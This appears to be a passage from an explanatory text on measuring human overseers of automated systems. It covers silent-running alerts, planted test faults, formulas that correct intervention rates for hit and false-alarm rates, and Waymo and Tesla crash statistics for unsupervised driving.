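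Across 17 comparisons, the alerts had no significant effect on quality of care at the one site that measured it. This doesn't settle whether the alerts were accurate, because a correct diagnosis on the list may not change a patient's treatment.

To measure correctness, reviewers could check the charts behind a random sample of hidden alerts. If they found 320 of 400 were right, the estimate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Hidden alerts suit this purpose because the clinician hasn't changed the chart in response to them. Reviewers would also need to check patients without an alert to find diagnoses the software missed.

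Silent running works less well for a system whose actions change what happens next. A company can run driving software in the background while a person drives, and compare its plans with what the person does. But once the two disagree, the software is planning from a position it might never have reached if it had been driving. A coding agent has the same problem, because its second command usually depends on the result of its first. Hiding the output also hides correct warnings. That may be acceptable when the warning is about a diagnosis missing from a list, but it is much less acceptable when the warning is about an overdose, like the one in San Francisco.

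### Planted faults

Airport security has a well-established way to test overseers during ordinary shifts. *Threat image projection* software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides as usual whether to flag the bag, and the software then displays a message that the threat was fictional. Because the right answer is known, the share of planted threats that a screener flags estimates the hit rate, h.

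The ordinary bags give the false-alarm rate, f, because real bombs are so rare that practically every bomb alarm on a bag without a planted image is false.

A car company can't use this shortcut. If it treated all the cautious overseer's interventions as false alarms, it would set f equal to the intervention rate and conclude that the car had no faults, however badly it drove. To measure f, the company needs occasions it knows are harmless, such as scripted manoeuvres on a test track or stretches of driving that experts have reviewed.

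Planted threats can make screeners look better than they are. Screeners may recognise pictures they have seen before, or notice where the software blended one badly into the bag. A real bomb may also be harder to spot than any in the picture library. Planting threats also makes them more common, and the prevalence effect suggests that people catch a larger share of threats when threats are more common.

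Measuring a hit rate of 97% to within three percentage points takes about 124 planted faults for each overseer. If the company plants faults on one occasion in a thousand, as often as System A's real faults occur, each overseer has to watch about 124,000 occasions. Planting them on one occasion in a hundred cuts this to about 12,400, but the overseer then faces 11 times as many faults as in normal service.

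Planted faults must also be harmless, which is easier to arrange with a coding agent's permission prompts than with a moving car. Deliberately making a car swerve towards a cyclist would require a simulator or a closed track, where the driver may be more alert than on a long, uneventful shift.

### Correcting the intervention rate

Once h and f are known, we can solve the formula for the intervention rate, r, to find the fault rate:

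φ = (r − f) / (h − f)

For the cautious overseer, r is 0.004966, h is 0.97 and f is 0.004. The formula gives 0.000966 / 0.966, or 0.001, which is System A's true fault rate. The next table shows how the estimate changes if the company measures h or f wrongly.

| Hit rate used, h | False-alarm rate used, f | Estimated fault rate, φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (correct) | 0.0040 (correct) | 0.00100 |
| 0.90 | 0.0040 | 0.00108 |
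| 0.97 | 0.0045 | 0.00048 |
| 0.97 | 0.0050 | −0.00004 |

An error of seven percentage points in the hit rate changes the estimated fault rate by only 8%. But if f is really 0.0045, the fault rate is half as high, and at 0.005 the formula gives a negative fault rate, which is impossible. The estimate is this sensitive to f because most of this overseer's interventions are needless, so the formula subtracts one number from another of nearly the same size.

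For the relaxed overseer, raising f by the same proportion, one-eighth, lowers the estimated fault rate by only 4%, because this overseer seldom intervenes needlessly. Using a hit rate of 70% instead of the correct 60% lowers the estimate by 14%. How much effort to spend on measuring each rate therefore depends on the overseer.

Measuring the cautious overseer's f to within 0.0005 takes about 61,000 occasions known to be harmless, and even then the fault rate is uncertain by 50% in either direction. Measuring f to within 0.0001 takes about 1.5 million such occasions.

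A cheaper approach combines planted faults with expert review. If p is the share of interventions that reviewers judge necessary, then

φ = r × p / h

For the cautious overseer, p is 19.5%. The company could estimate the fault rate to within about 20% without measuring f by reviewing 400 randomly chosen interventions, provided the reviewers make no mistakes and the planted faults give the right hit rate.

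### Auditing uneventful operation

Auditors can look directly for missed faults by examining occasions when the overseer did not interrupt the system. Random sampling is inefficient if the overseer misses few faults. The cautious overseer leaves one fault in about 33,000 uninterrupted occasions, so an audit of 10,000 would probably find none. A common rule of thumb would then put the upper 95% confidence limit on the missed-fault rate at three divided by the sample size, or 3 in 10,000, which is about ten times the true rate.

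Auditors are more likely to find missed faults if software flags suspicious moments, such as hard braking or a very small gap to another vehicle. Suppose the flags cover 1% of the relaxed overseer's uninterrupted occasions but 80% of the 400 missed faults. Auditors who reviewed 1,000 flagged occasions would then find about 32 faults. The other 80 missed faults are spread over some 989,000 unflagged occasions, so auditors who reviewed 1,000 of those would most likely find none.

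The flags therefore largely determine what the audit finds. If the car's sensors fail to detect a cyclist, a flag that uses the same sensor data won't trigger when the car passes too close.

### Driving without an overseer

When nobody supervises the system, there are no interventions to interpret, but nobody catches its faults either. System A has 1,000 faults in a million occasions, and the cautious overseer lets 30 of them through. Without an overseer, all 1,000 get through, about 33 times as many. A good accident record under supervision is therefore weak evidence that the car can drive alone.

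The largest record of unsupervised driving comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious injury or death** | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| **Any injury** | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| **Airbag deployment in any vehicle** | 0.29 | 1.61 |

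The published 95% reduction in serious crashes, or 55 fewer, implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, about 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement, so chance can't explain the result.

The comparison depends on choosing similar roads and crashes. Waymo uses local crash data and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The human figures exclude freeways, and the cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

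Crash definitions also differ. Self-driving companies have to report minor contacts that human drivers often don't report to the police. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore limits its main comparison to crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment.

Crash rates don't measure how often a driving system commits faults either. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, so the total includes cases where its car stops correctly and is hit from behind, but leaves out cases where its car runs a red light at an empty junction.

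Removing the overseer can look safer than it is if the routes change at the same time. Suppose a car crashes once per million miles on easy roads and five times per million on difficult ones. With a safety driver, the company tests it equally on both, and it averages three crashes per million miles. The company then removes the driver only on easy roads, where the car crashes once per million miles. The car now looks three times as safe, though its software hasn't changed. Companies have good reason to start driverless service where their cars perform best, so a fair comparison has to cover the same roads, conditions and software version.

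Serious crashes are also too rare for a small fleet to estimate their rate precisely. By September 2020, Waymo's driverless cars had driven 65,000 miles and had one collision, in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. That record is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 86 collisions per million miles.

Tesla's 2026 claims show the same difficulty. In July, the company announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). In September, it put the total at one million miles. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, objects that government documents had listed at least 17 incidents by May. Dow also notes that Tesla still allows occasional remote control, so people remain partly involved.

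In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would drive a million miles without one about 81% of the time, so a crash-free record over that distance is very weak evidence that a fleet is safer. A fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it did better than human drivers.

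Less severe crashes provide evidence sooner, but they are harder to compare. Fortune (2026) reports the news site Electrek's estimate that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed once every 57,000 miles over about 800,000 paid miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. The crashes include a car backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph, which many human drivers would never report. A human must also have monitored the cars for at least half of those miles, since Tesla's unsupervised total was only about 380,000 five months later.

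On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't make clear whether this total includes supervised driving. If it does, the record would omit crashes that a human monitor prevented, and the total can't be used to calculate how often the cars crash on their own.
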